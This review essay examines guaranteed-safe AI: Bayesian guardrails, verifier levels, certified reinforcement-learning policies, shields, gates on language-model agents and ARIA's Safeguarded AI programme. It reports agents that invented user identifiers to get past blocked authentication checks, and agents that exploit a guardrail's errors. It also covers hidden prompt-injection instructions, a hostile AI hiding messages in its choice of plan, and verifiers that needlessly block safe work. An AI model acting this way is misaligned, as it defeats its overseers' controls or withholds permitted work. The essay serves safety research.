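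Data can remove a model that predicts the observations badly. Model C gives the action a 30% chance of harm and model A gives it 0.1%, so each harmless trial multiplies C's posterior relative to A's by about 0.7. At a cut-off of 1%, one harmless trial would discard C, and at a cut-off of 0.05% it would take nine. But if C is correct, nine trials have a 96% chance of causing the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. A system that obeys the rule never runs those trials, so the evidence has to come from simulation, similar but safer actions, or other people's experience. If all the surviving models make the same predictions about those sources and disagree only about the forbidden action, the system could refuse a harmless action forever.

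Bengio and colleagues describe two models that data cannot distinguish. In one, the harm signal shows when harm has happened, and in the other, it shows when harm has been recorded. Both make the same predictions as long as the recording equipment works, so the ratio of their posteriors stays the same. With a low enough cut-off, both very probably remain in the set. If the first model counts tampering with the equipment as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper, even with no such attempt in the data. The same caution about untested possibilities also makes the guardrail block harmless actions in other cases.

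Data do not reduce the randomness within the true model either. If an action causes harm 2% of the time, then even with perfect knowledge the estimated risk will be 2%, and the system will be right to refuse the action at δ = 1%. Data also cannot update probabilities where the model has none. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the verifier to approve an action only if it is safe for all of them. This keeps the model readable, but including reckless driving in the set can rule out a manoeuvre, however rare such driving is.

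### When the true model is missing

The theorems above assume that the true model is on the list. To show what can go wrong otherwise, Bengio and colleagues describe a system that observes flips of a fair coin but considers only two theories, one in which heads is more likely and one in which tails is. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% under the first theory and 40% under the second. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds never settle, and the system becomes almost certain of each theory infinitely often. After 100 flips, the chance that it is more than 99% sure of one of these false theories is already about 27%. If an action were safe under one theory and dangerous under the other, a guardrail with a cut-off of a few per cent could approve or reject it depending on how recent flips happened to land.

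With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations, but a theory can predict everyday observations well and still be wrong about a rare danger. Delgrange imagines a warehouse delivery robot that learned mainly in the central corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The verifier should treat the route as uncertified, but it needs an estimate of where the model is unreliable to do that. Delgrange notes that existing estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same when the agent's behaviour changes.

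An unsigned forum essay, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this assumption makes the guarantee circular. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected that a world model only moves the difficulty. The objection is strong for a general-purpose assistant, but the acceptance rule needs a weaker assumption than the theorems do. It remains sound if, for each action, at least one model in the set does not underestimate the probability of harm. A deliberately pessimistic model can meet this condition, and engineers may be able to justify one in the well-understood domains that Ammann has in mind. It is harder to show that such a model is pessimistic enough everywhere while still allowing some actions.

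Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so a long plan needs a very accurate model.

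The probabilities must also be right. Exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation for realistic problems, so developers would train a neural network to estimate the posterior. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computation and do not need unlimited data. But the network may be wrong at any given moment, and an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept may find the network's errors, just as an attack finds adversarial examples, so the risk estimator would itself need to be robust.

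### Levels of guarantee

"Guaranteed" can mean several things in this proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
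| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
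| 5 | None needed; the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The searches of levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
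| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including full proof |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" classifies only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong, although its definition of guaranteed-safe AI also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit. A sound robustness certificate for a classifier reaches level 9 on the verifier scale. The Bayesian guardrail would have a learned world model at about level 2 on the world-model scale. Its verifier could approach level 9 if the posteriors were exact and the true theory were among the candidates. If neural networks estimated the posteriors, and the estimates merely improved with more computation, the verifier would be closer to level 6.

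One system can mix levels, for example by using a very strict model for its sensors and a weaker one for the people around it. Its overall guarantee is still limited by the weakest necessary part, since a perfect proof about a poor model provides little assurance about the world.

A co-author introduced the paper by Bengio and colleagues to an online forum of alignment researchers and agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. The co-author described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety. LawZero, the Montreal organisation where Bengio and some of his co-authors work, has begun work on a product. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that developers could attach to existing models.

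## What has certification cost in systems that act?

The closest evidence on how much performance would be lost under the acceptance rule comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's policy, often a neural network, chooses an action in each state of its environment. Some researchers certify how much reward a policy would still collect if an attacker altered its observations. Others check each action before the agent takes it and substitute a safer one if the check fails. Each task has its own reward scale, so rewards can be compared only within a task.

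### Certified reward

A classifier's three accuracies correspond to three kinds of reward for a policy. Ordinary reward is what the policy collects without an attack. Attack-tested reward is what it collects while an attacker alters each observation within a ball of radius ε. Certified reward is a proven lower limit on what it would collect under any such attack.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) illustrates the calculation with a two-step task. The state starts at 1, and the policy picks an action equal to the state it observes. The reward is the state plus the action, and this sum is also the next state. Without an attack, the rewards are 2 and 4, for a total of 6. If an attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the second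 state both lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation then lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The certified reward is the sum of the two lower bounds, 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. The bound is exact here because an attacker who lowers both observations by 0.5 reduces the total to 4.

Their method, CAROL, applies the same interval arithmetic to neural networks. It passes intervals through the policy and through a learned model of the environment at each step, and widens them to allow for the model's measured error. Training penalises the policy when its certified reward falls too far below its ordinary reward, much as certified training does for classifiers. Tests on four simulated robots compared CAROL with the learning method it builds on, which has no such penalty:

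| Robot | Ordinary reward, no penalty | Ordinary reward, CAROL | Attack-tested reward, no penalty | Attack-tested reward, CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 3,290 | 2,874 | 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 5,697 | 406 | 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 5,822 | 2,315 | 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,784 | 3,617 | 3,774 |

Ordinary reward rose by 41% on Ant, fell by 24% on HalfCheetah and changed by about 1% on the other two. The size of the loss on HalfCheetah is uncertain because CAROL's results there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,402. The gain on Ant may have come from smoother behaviour. A policy that learns inside an imperfect model can exploit the model's errors, and a penalty on abrupt reactions to small differences makes this harder.

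The table shows the effect of training for a certificate, but the certified rewards are only for a radius of 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller than the attack radii of 0.05 and 0.075. Even at that radius, CAROL could not give a good bound for Ant over 10 steps or for HalfCheetah over 20, because the looseness in its bounds accumulates. A full episode can last 1,000 steps, so the proof gap over a whole episode is probably very large.

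*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead certified policies after training, using a form of randomised smoothing. The policies use networks that estimate each action's value, the total future reward it should lead to. CROP averages these values over noisy copies of the observation, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and puts them into the smoothing formula in place of the vote shares. If the best action has a rescaled value of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.55, noise with σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of only 0.03. A small radius matters less here than for a classifier because, if the value estimates are right, an attacker who makes the agent take the runner-up reduces its reward only slightly.

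One version of CROP bounds the total reward by calculating, for each state, how large a disturbance must be before the agent could choose its second-best action, then its third-best, and so on. It then follows every course of events that a given disturbance allows and uses the lowest total as the bound. This works only in environments without randomness.

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods. On the Atari game Freeway, the certified reward of the most robust policies equalled their attack-tested reward over a wide range of radii, so the proof gap was zero. On Pong, this version of CROP could guarantee a non-zero reward only against small disturbances. Smoothing needs noise to certify anything, and Freeway policies can tolerate much more noise than Pong policies. Some policies with the same attack-tested reward had very different certified rewards, as also happens with classifiers.

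### How a shield works

A shield aims to keep an agent out of states that its designers have declared unsafe. It relies on a backup policy that pursues safety alone, and each step goes as follows:

1. The task policy, which pursues reward, proposes an action.
2. The shield estimates the probability that the agent will ever reach an unsafe state if it takes this action and then follows the backup policy for good.
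3. If the probability is below the allowance for this step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses one.

A driver follows the same rule by approaching a wall only at speeds at which the brakes can still stop the car in time. A better backup policy lets the shield approve more actions, just as better brakes let the driver go faster.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove in *RECREG* that such an agent breaks the safety rule with probability at most ε. They assume that the backup policy is safe enough from the start, that the shield's estimates are correct and that the allowances for all the steps add up to no more than ε. At the last step where the task policy acts, the shield has approved taking that action and then following the backup policy, so the risk from then on is below that step's allowance. Earlier steps add at most their own allowances. The proof holds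 for any task policy, so nobody has to verify the task policy or retrain it to suit the verifier.

How the shield measures and divides risk affects how many actions it blocks. Dividing a total risk of 5% evenly over 100 steps allows 0.05% for each, which Goodall and Belardinelli consider too cautious in most cases. They prefer to start with the full 5% and subtract only the immediate risk of each action taken. An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimated an action's risk by assuming that the task policy would continue afterwards with the shield correcting it. This can block an action even when a safe retreat exists.

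The same approach works with a learned model if the shield allows for the model's uncertainty. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* on continuous control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. A Gaussian process predicts the next state and a margin of error. The backup is a simple linear controller with a known region it never leaves. The shield allows an action if the backup could, with high probability, return the system to this region within a set number of steps without breaking a safety limit. The agent can therefore use many states outside the region. Goodall and Belardinelli report no violations and more reward than other safe-learning methods. However, the method requires a trusted controller and region, and someone would first have to find these for a general-purpose system.

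### Intended and needless restriction

When a shield lowers an agent's reward, some of the loss may be intended, because the agent could earn that reward only by breaking the safety limit. Any loss that comes from blocking safe actions is needless. An experiment can separate the two by training the same agent without a shield, with a shield that uses the environment's true probabilities, and with a shield that uses learned probabilities.

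Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in five small environments. The learned shield starts out knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It estimates a range for each probability and assumes the worst case. It allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action passes, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. In the gravity environment, the agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well without crashing into it:

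| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The learned shield lowers reward by 22.1 points. A shield that uses the true probabilities still lowers it by about 10.5 points, so that part of the loss is mostly intended. The other 11.6 points are lost needlessly, with only a 0.6 percentage point reduction in unsafe episodes.

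In another environment, crossroads, all of the lost reward is intended. The agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at every step. Without a shield, it takes the risky road, earns a reward of 9.57 and ends 40.1% of its episodes unsafely. With the learned shield, it takes the safe road, earns 5.12 and is never unsafe. When Brorholt and colleagues shortened the shield's lookahead to 75 steps or fewer, the agent went back to the risky road.

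Much of the needless loss comes from a lack of data. At first every action looks unsafe, so the shield uses its fallback rule at most steps. It then steers the agent away from states with too few visits to judge, which prevents the visits that would show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explored at random. Without these exceptions, the agent missed better routes in the gravity environment and one other. But the exceptions also allowed unsafe actions during training.

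The shield also provides weaker protection than its 5% limit suggests. In an aircraft-avoidance task, 8.3% of the agent's episodes were unsafe, because the limit applies separately in each state and the fallback rule can allow riskier actions. The default probability ranges also have no statistical guarantee when estimated from finite data. Ranges with such a guarantee need more data, and sometimes they never became narrow enough for the shield to approve actions regularly.

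### How much data a shield needs

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) reduces needless restriction with a violation budget, a limit on the probability that the agent will break the rule from its current state onward. After each action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state so that the average is no more than its previous budget.

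Suppose the budget is 5%, and an action leads to state A 90% of the time and to state B 10% of the time. A carries no risk, but from B even the best policy breaks the rule 40% of the time. The total risk is 0.1 × 40% = 4%, so the shield allows the action.

If the developers do not know the 10% figure, they have to estimate it. After 100 trials in which the action led to B ten times, a 95% confidence interval for the probability extends up to 17.6%. The shield has to use this worst case, which puts the estimated risk at 7%, so it blocks a safe action. After 1,000 trials with 100 visits to B, the upper limit falls to 12.0% and the estimated risk to 4.8%, so the shield allows the action. The full method needs even more trials because it divides its permitted chance of error among all the transitions in the model.

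Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and with exact calculation, their shield allows the agent to follow any policy that is safe under every model in the set. The remaining needless loss then comes from uncertainty about the model. They tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with coloured bombs and Pacman, and drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The agent earned much less reward with few samples than it did with a shield built from the true probabilities, but came close with many. In one version of Pacman, they could not build a shield from few samples. Agents using a shield built from the best estimates, with no error margin, often earned more reward when samples were few, but they frequently broke the safety limit.

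The data for this method came from a simulator, where dangerous actions harm nobody. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model because it learns to estimate risk directly from experience. The paper proves that the shield still allows the best safe behaviour in environments without randomness. The bound on harm during training depends on how accurate the risk estimates are.

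A shield can cause needless loss even with perfect knowledge of the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their *RECREG* shield with ProbShield, an earlier method that uses a violation budget, and gave both the true probabilities. On a task with coloured bombs and a 99% safety target, *RECREG* earned 26.3 and ProbShield earned 19.0, and both met the target to within sampling error. ProbShield is harder to learn with because the agent must learn how to divide the budget as well as what to do. A better shield with the same knowledge might therefore have recovered some of the 10.5 points of intended loss in the gravity environment, so that figure is an upper estimate.

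### Shields that cost little

In some tasks, obeying the safety rule also helps the agent earn reward. Goodall and Belardinelli tested a version of their *RECREG* shield on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The agent saw only images and learned its own world model from them. One rule required it to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. Under this rule, the shielded agent earned more reward than the comparison methods and seldom broke the rule. An agent without constraints also seldom broke it, since good play already requires most of the same behavior. The shield's guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate, which nobody has proved.

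Checking longer plans can also help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, whereas an earlier method checked only one or a few steps ahead. In LogiCity, a simulated environment for safe navigation, training became considerably safer and task performance stayed the same.

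These two studies and the one that used Gaussian processes do not separate intended from needless loss, because none reports results for a shield with perfect knowledge as a comparison. The experiments by Brorholt and colleagues and by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can separate the two, as can the bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues, which included a guardrail that knew the true risks.

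### Language-model agents

Language-model agents act by issuing tool calls, which are commands that send an email, edit a file or move money. A gate can check each call before it takes effect. How much performance the agent loses depends largely on what the gate has to check.

Checking the form of an agent's commands can have little effect on how well it does its tasks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system in which agents write their instructions as program code. A compiler rejects any program that could use a permission it was not given, cause effects it was not allowed, or leak information from parts that should be self-contained. Agents showed no significant loss in task performance on tests of customer service and software repair. The compiler can check these properties without a world model because they depend only on the code. When the compiler rejects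 a program, the agent can usually rewrite it.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents AGENT-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before opening the account. AGENT-C applies the rules while the model is generating a command, so the model produces a permitted command instead of losing a turn to a refusal. Every run obeyed the rules, and agents completed at least as many tasks as with other guardrails. This comparison does not show how task completion would differ with no guardrail.

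Judging what a command means is harder. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied gates that use a second model to score each request and block those above a threshold. Ray set the threshold from known violations so that the gate would miss at most a chosen share of new ones, provided they resemble the known ones. The test used 97 legitimate tasks, 35 malicious goals and 23 judge models.

When the target was to miss at most 5% of malicious goals, the certified threshold blocked everything, whichever judge Ray used. The small sample is enough to explain this. Each threshold was set using about half of the 35 malicious goals, and the standard method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/19, or 5.3%, from 18 examples, so even a gate with a perfect judge would have had to block everything. With a 10% target, a gate using one of the better judges missed 1% of the malicious goals but needlessly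 blocked 78% of the tasks labeled legitimate in the test.

In a separate experiment, Ray ran a small agent through 949 episodes without a gate and with each of two uncertified gates. An attack here is an instruction hidden in data the agent reads.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25.4% | 4.7% |
| Lighter | 12% | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| Stricter | 78% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

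The stricter gate blocked more than three-quarters of the calls, but the number of completed tasks fell by only 29%. The share of blocked actions is therefore a poor measure of lost work here, whereas a classifier loses every correct answer it withholds.

A block also changes what the agent does next. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically without a gate and differently with one, because after a block one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Developers therefore cannot use records of an agent running without a gate to work out how much performance it would lose with one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that responded to blocks by inventing user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or by finding other unsafe routes. It concludes that no existing verification method is sound, complete and scalable and also preserves the agent's usefulness.

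### How small these environments are

The environments Brorholt and colleagues used have between 202 and 2,000 states. A power grid, one of the uses Ammann suggests for guaranteed-safe AI, has far more, since just 100 switches, each open or closed, can be set in about 10³⁰ ways. Delgrange notes that current shielding methods either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains.

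In theory, the amount of data needed for a guarantee grows quickly. A theorem in *RECREG* gives the number of times an agent must try each action in each state before its learned model supports a guarantee. For 400 states, four actions, a ten-step horizon, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, that number is about four billion, before multiplying by a constant factor. Such formulas can be very pessimistic, since Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needed at most 20,000 samples of each action in each state in their experiments. But their method still samples every action in every state, which would be impossible for the grid with 100 switches unless a simpler model grouped its states together.

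## Does the image-classification record predict the cost for guaranteed-safe AI?

Certified classifiers show why a system can lose useful behaviour when it has to meet a guarantee, but they don't reliably predict how much guaranteed-safe AI would lose. Some differences between the two cases suggest a larger loss and others a smaller one, and most of these differences depend on the task.

### What the verifier has to check

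The argument from precedent rests on the claim that requiring proof caused a large loss of accuracy in image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 results support this claim at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but no longer support it at the small ℓ2 radius.

The argument then assumes that guaranteed-safe AI makes the same demand. It does in one respect, because its verifier must cover every possibility in a set before it approves anything. But developers of certifiable classifiers also had to change the network so that the verifier could analyze it, and that change caused much of the accuracy loss. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, describes a system that avoids this step. In a comment under Ammann's reply to critics, he agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that verifying a large transformer directly is unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a "gatekeeper" program between the AI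 and the world. The AI may use any method to find a solution, but it must supply a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and blocks the solution if the proof fails.

Recovery-based shields in reinforcement learning are the best evidence that this separation can work, because their safety proof holds for any task policy. Guaranteed-safe AI built this way need not have an equivalent of the accuracy loss seen in image classification. It would still have a proof gap, which can be large. For example, the teacher network that Melis and colleagues used was robust but could not be certified.

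The image-classification record applies directly if the world model or the specification contains a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications in which networks recognise concepts that are hard to define by hand, and Ammann expects some world models to include small networks. If a robot must stay a metre away from any person and uses a network to identify people, a proof about the robot has to cover that network's mistakes. Making the network certifiable could reduce its accuracy, as it did for classifiers on CIFAR-10.

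### A set with no agreed size

Researchers who certify classifiers choose a radius, and anyone can then compute which images are in the ball. Under the ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10, increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 raises the accuracy loss of the best networks from 17 points to 41. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable size for the ambiguity set of a system that acts, so even if the classifier tables applied to such a system, a forecaster would not know which row to use.

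There are reasons to expect the set to be large. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a guarantee about the world needs detailed and complete data on the starting state of the relevant parts of the world. Ammann correctly replies that only exact predictions need complete data, but a verifier that doesn't know the starting state has to cover every state consistent with the data, and some of those may lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to infer from observation.

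The specification is also harder to write. A robustness certificate only has to specify that the label stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that developers would need a very detailed world model to forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, since the harm depends on what people do with the advice. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and a formal definition that doesn't match what they mean will block acceptable actions or certify harmful ones.

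Both difficulties are more serious in some domains than in others. Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, for example that a robot must avoid collisions or that a drone must stay in a safe region. Designers have also built adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridges show that imperfect models can support designs that are very reliable and still useful. They are weaker evidence about a powerful AI, which might search for designs that satisfy the rules and still fail.

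Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but three imaginary springs imitated it well enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann notes that this simplified model has no certified limit on its error. A guarantee would need such a limit, and the verifier would have to allow for the worst error within it.

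Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a general reason for optimism. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is better evidence for good predictions than for good certificates, because an AI's predictions might be accurate only for the plans it favours, and might take a form that no person can audit.

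Bounds on a sequence of actions can widen at every step, as they did for CAROL's simulated robots. If they widen by half with each step, they are 2.25 times as wide after two steps and more than 3,000 times as wide after 20. Dickson expects guarantees to hold "over short periods of time" at best. Ammann accepts that the periods may be short, and describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture that needs only short ones. It works much like the recovery-based shields. An advanced controller keeps control only while the verifier can confirm, for the next two steps or so, that a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety.

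The system measures its actual state throughout the task, so uncertainty need not accumulate. The design suits a vehicle or an industrial process, where sensors can measure the state and a backup can restore it. It helps much less with irreversible actions, such as publishing a dangerous genetic sequence.

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can refine its analysis of the part of the problem that caused it. Branch and bound does this for neural networks by splitting the problem into cases. Ammann suggests a comparable refinement for her rule about viruses, because the rule would also block some helpful gene therapies. Researchers would first flag every DNA fragment that might help a virus enter human cells. They would then look for an antibody that neutralises the protein each fragment encodes, and forbid only the fragments for which none exists. She concedes that this is too hard for current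 technology. Refining a world model may also take laboratory work, whereas splitting cases in a network takes only computing time.

The over-approximations could therefore be much looser than those for pixels, or tight enough to be useful. Forecasters can't predict which from the classifier record, because that depends on what people know about the domain.

### What a refusal costs

The argument from precedent treats every safe action that the verifier can't approve as lost work. For a system that acts, a better estimate is

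lost value = share of decisions in which no good plan passes × (value of the best safe plan − value of the fallback)

Suppose a power-grid controller finds no certifiable plan on 40% of days. The total loss is 2% if it can fall back on yesterday's schedule and that schedule is worth 95% as much as the best safe plan, but 40% if the fallback is worth nothing. A classifier that withholds its answer always has a worthless fallback, because a blank earns no credit on a benchmark.

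An agent can also reduce refusals by proposing another plan. If each proposal has an independent 20% chance of passing, ten proposals give an 89% chance that at least one does. But if the proposals all fail for the same reason, such as one surviving world model predicting harm from nearly everything, more attempts won't help. Ray's experiment with language-model agents gives some support for the optimistic case, since the stricter gate reduced completed work far less than its share of blocked calls would suggest, but that gate had no certificate.

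Some critics worry that a hostile AI free to choose among plans could hide a message or a harmful effect in a solution that passes the check. Ammann answers that the verifier could require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information, whereas an AI that may choose among 1,024 acceptable plans can convey ten bits. Unless the specification named a unique best plan, this strict rule would exclude most practical planning, since a delivery company, for example, usually has many acceptable routes. Ammann would also accept a looser rule that caps the information in the choice. Under either rule, the less people trust the AI, the less they can rely on repeated proposals to keep refusals rare.

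Developers can also make certification easier by narrowing the task. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) claimed that provable compliance with human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, which is a stronger claim than the later definition of guaranteed-safe AI. One of its examples was a machine that synthesises DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine would have to prove each sequence safe for humans, which would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant a much simpler arrangement, in which a safety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would be provably unable to make any others.

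A list of approved sequences makes the proof feasible because the board makes the biological judgments. But a useful new sequence has to wait until the board approves it. A benchmark limited to listed sequences would show almost no loss, even if the rule held back a great deal of research.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates of guaranteed-safe AI generally point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are important. Ammann replied that many narrow applications, all made with the same tools, could together cover a wide range of uses. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the method could verify, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

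Such a figure would be hard to get. Researchers can count the correct answers a classifier loses because they know the correct labels. When a gate blocks an unfamiliar action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been safe. Brorholt and colleagues could distinguish needless restrictions from intended ones only because they knew the probabilities in their simulated environments. A company could ask experts to review a sample of refused plans, but they would be least reliable in situations nobody had met before.

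### Too cautious, or wrong about the world?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI raise two separate objections: that the verifier will be so conservative that it refuses most useful actions, and that the world model will be false, so the verifier approves harmful ones. The image-classification record is evidence about the first objection but provides little evidence about the second. Classifiers are certified against a perturbation ball, which is a mathematical definition and so cannot misdescribe the world, although it may not match what a given attacker can do.

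Dickson's objections are mostly about whether the world model is true. In a passage that Ammann quotes, Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, whose engineers verified the landing software before it reached Mars. This guaranteed that the program would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely, since a defective transistor could still have ruined the landing. Hatfield-Dodds raises the same concern in remarking that a world model only moves the problem, and suggests that researchers spend their time modelling threats directly. Neither objection implies a loss of performance. A false world model might even make a system look more useful, because the system would refuse less often than it should.

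Ammann's main reply is to make the model more conservative, which means enlarging the set of models until it includes the truth. This is a good answer to Dickson's objection that the set may omit what will really happen, but if the set becomes too large, Hatfield-Dodds can object that its bounds are vacuous. The proposal works only in domains where some set is large enough to include the truth and small enough to give useful bounds. Ammann believes that electrical grids and supply chains are such domains, but no one has yet published a set for either that is shown to meet both conditions.

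Runtime monitoring helps somewhat, because if a system can detect when its model is failing, the model doesn't need to include every unlikely possibility from the start. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but comments that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. But the comment does show that a conditional guarantee is much weaker than the name "guaranteed-safe AI" suggests. A participant in the same discussion who works on guaranteed-safe AI called the name a misnomer and described the approach as one layer of protection among several.

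Critics and advocates disagree partly because they have different guarantees in mind. Dickson says that advocates hope to guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Ammann rejects this description, and gives the example of a typical guarantee that part of a machine has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path" claim is closer to the position Dickson attacks. Allowing some chance of failure reduces refusals, so a forecast based on absolute guarantees would overstate the loss.

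Dickson raises another problem that no classifier benchmark covers. A user who receives a proof about a machine needs to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them, and that this machine has no hidden defects or back doors. Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. More than a year later, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann still listed the problem among those that need further work.

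### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter replied that several funded projects would serve as tests, many of them paid for by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through a gatekeeper.

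In April 2025, nine teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team in the ARIA programme works on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes, but the page has no figures comparing a certified planner's performance with an ordinary one's.

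The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a strand of machine-learning research meant to produce AI that could use its verification tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without special funding. Ammann, now the programme's director, writes that the £18 million set aside for that strand went towards the verification tools.

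ARIA then shifted its applications focus from physical systems to cybersecurity. It dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes, though projects already under way may finish. It now provides £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

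ARIA says it made the change because rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason concerns the performance lost to certification, so the change is no evidence that certified controllers performed badly. It does, however, postpone the evidence that would help a forecast most. Ammann still lists power grids and transport as later applications, including systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

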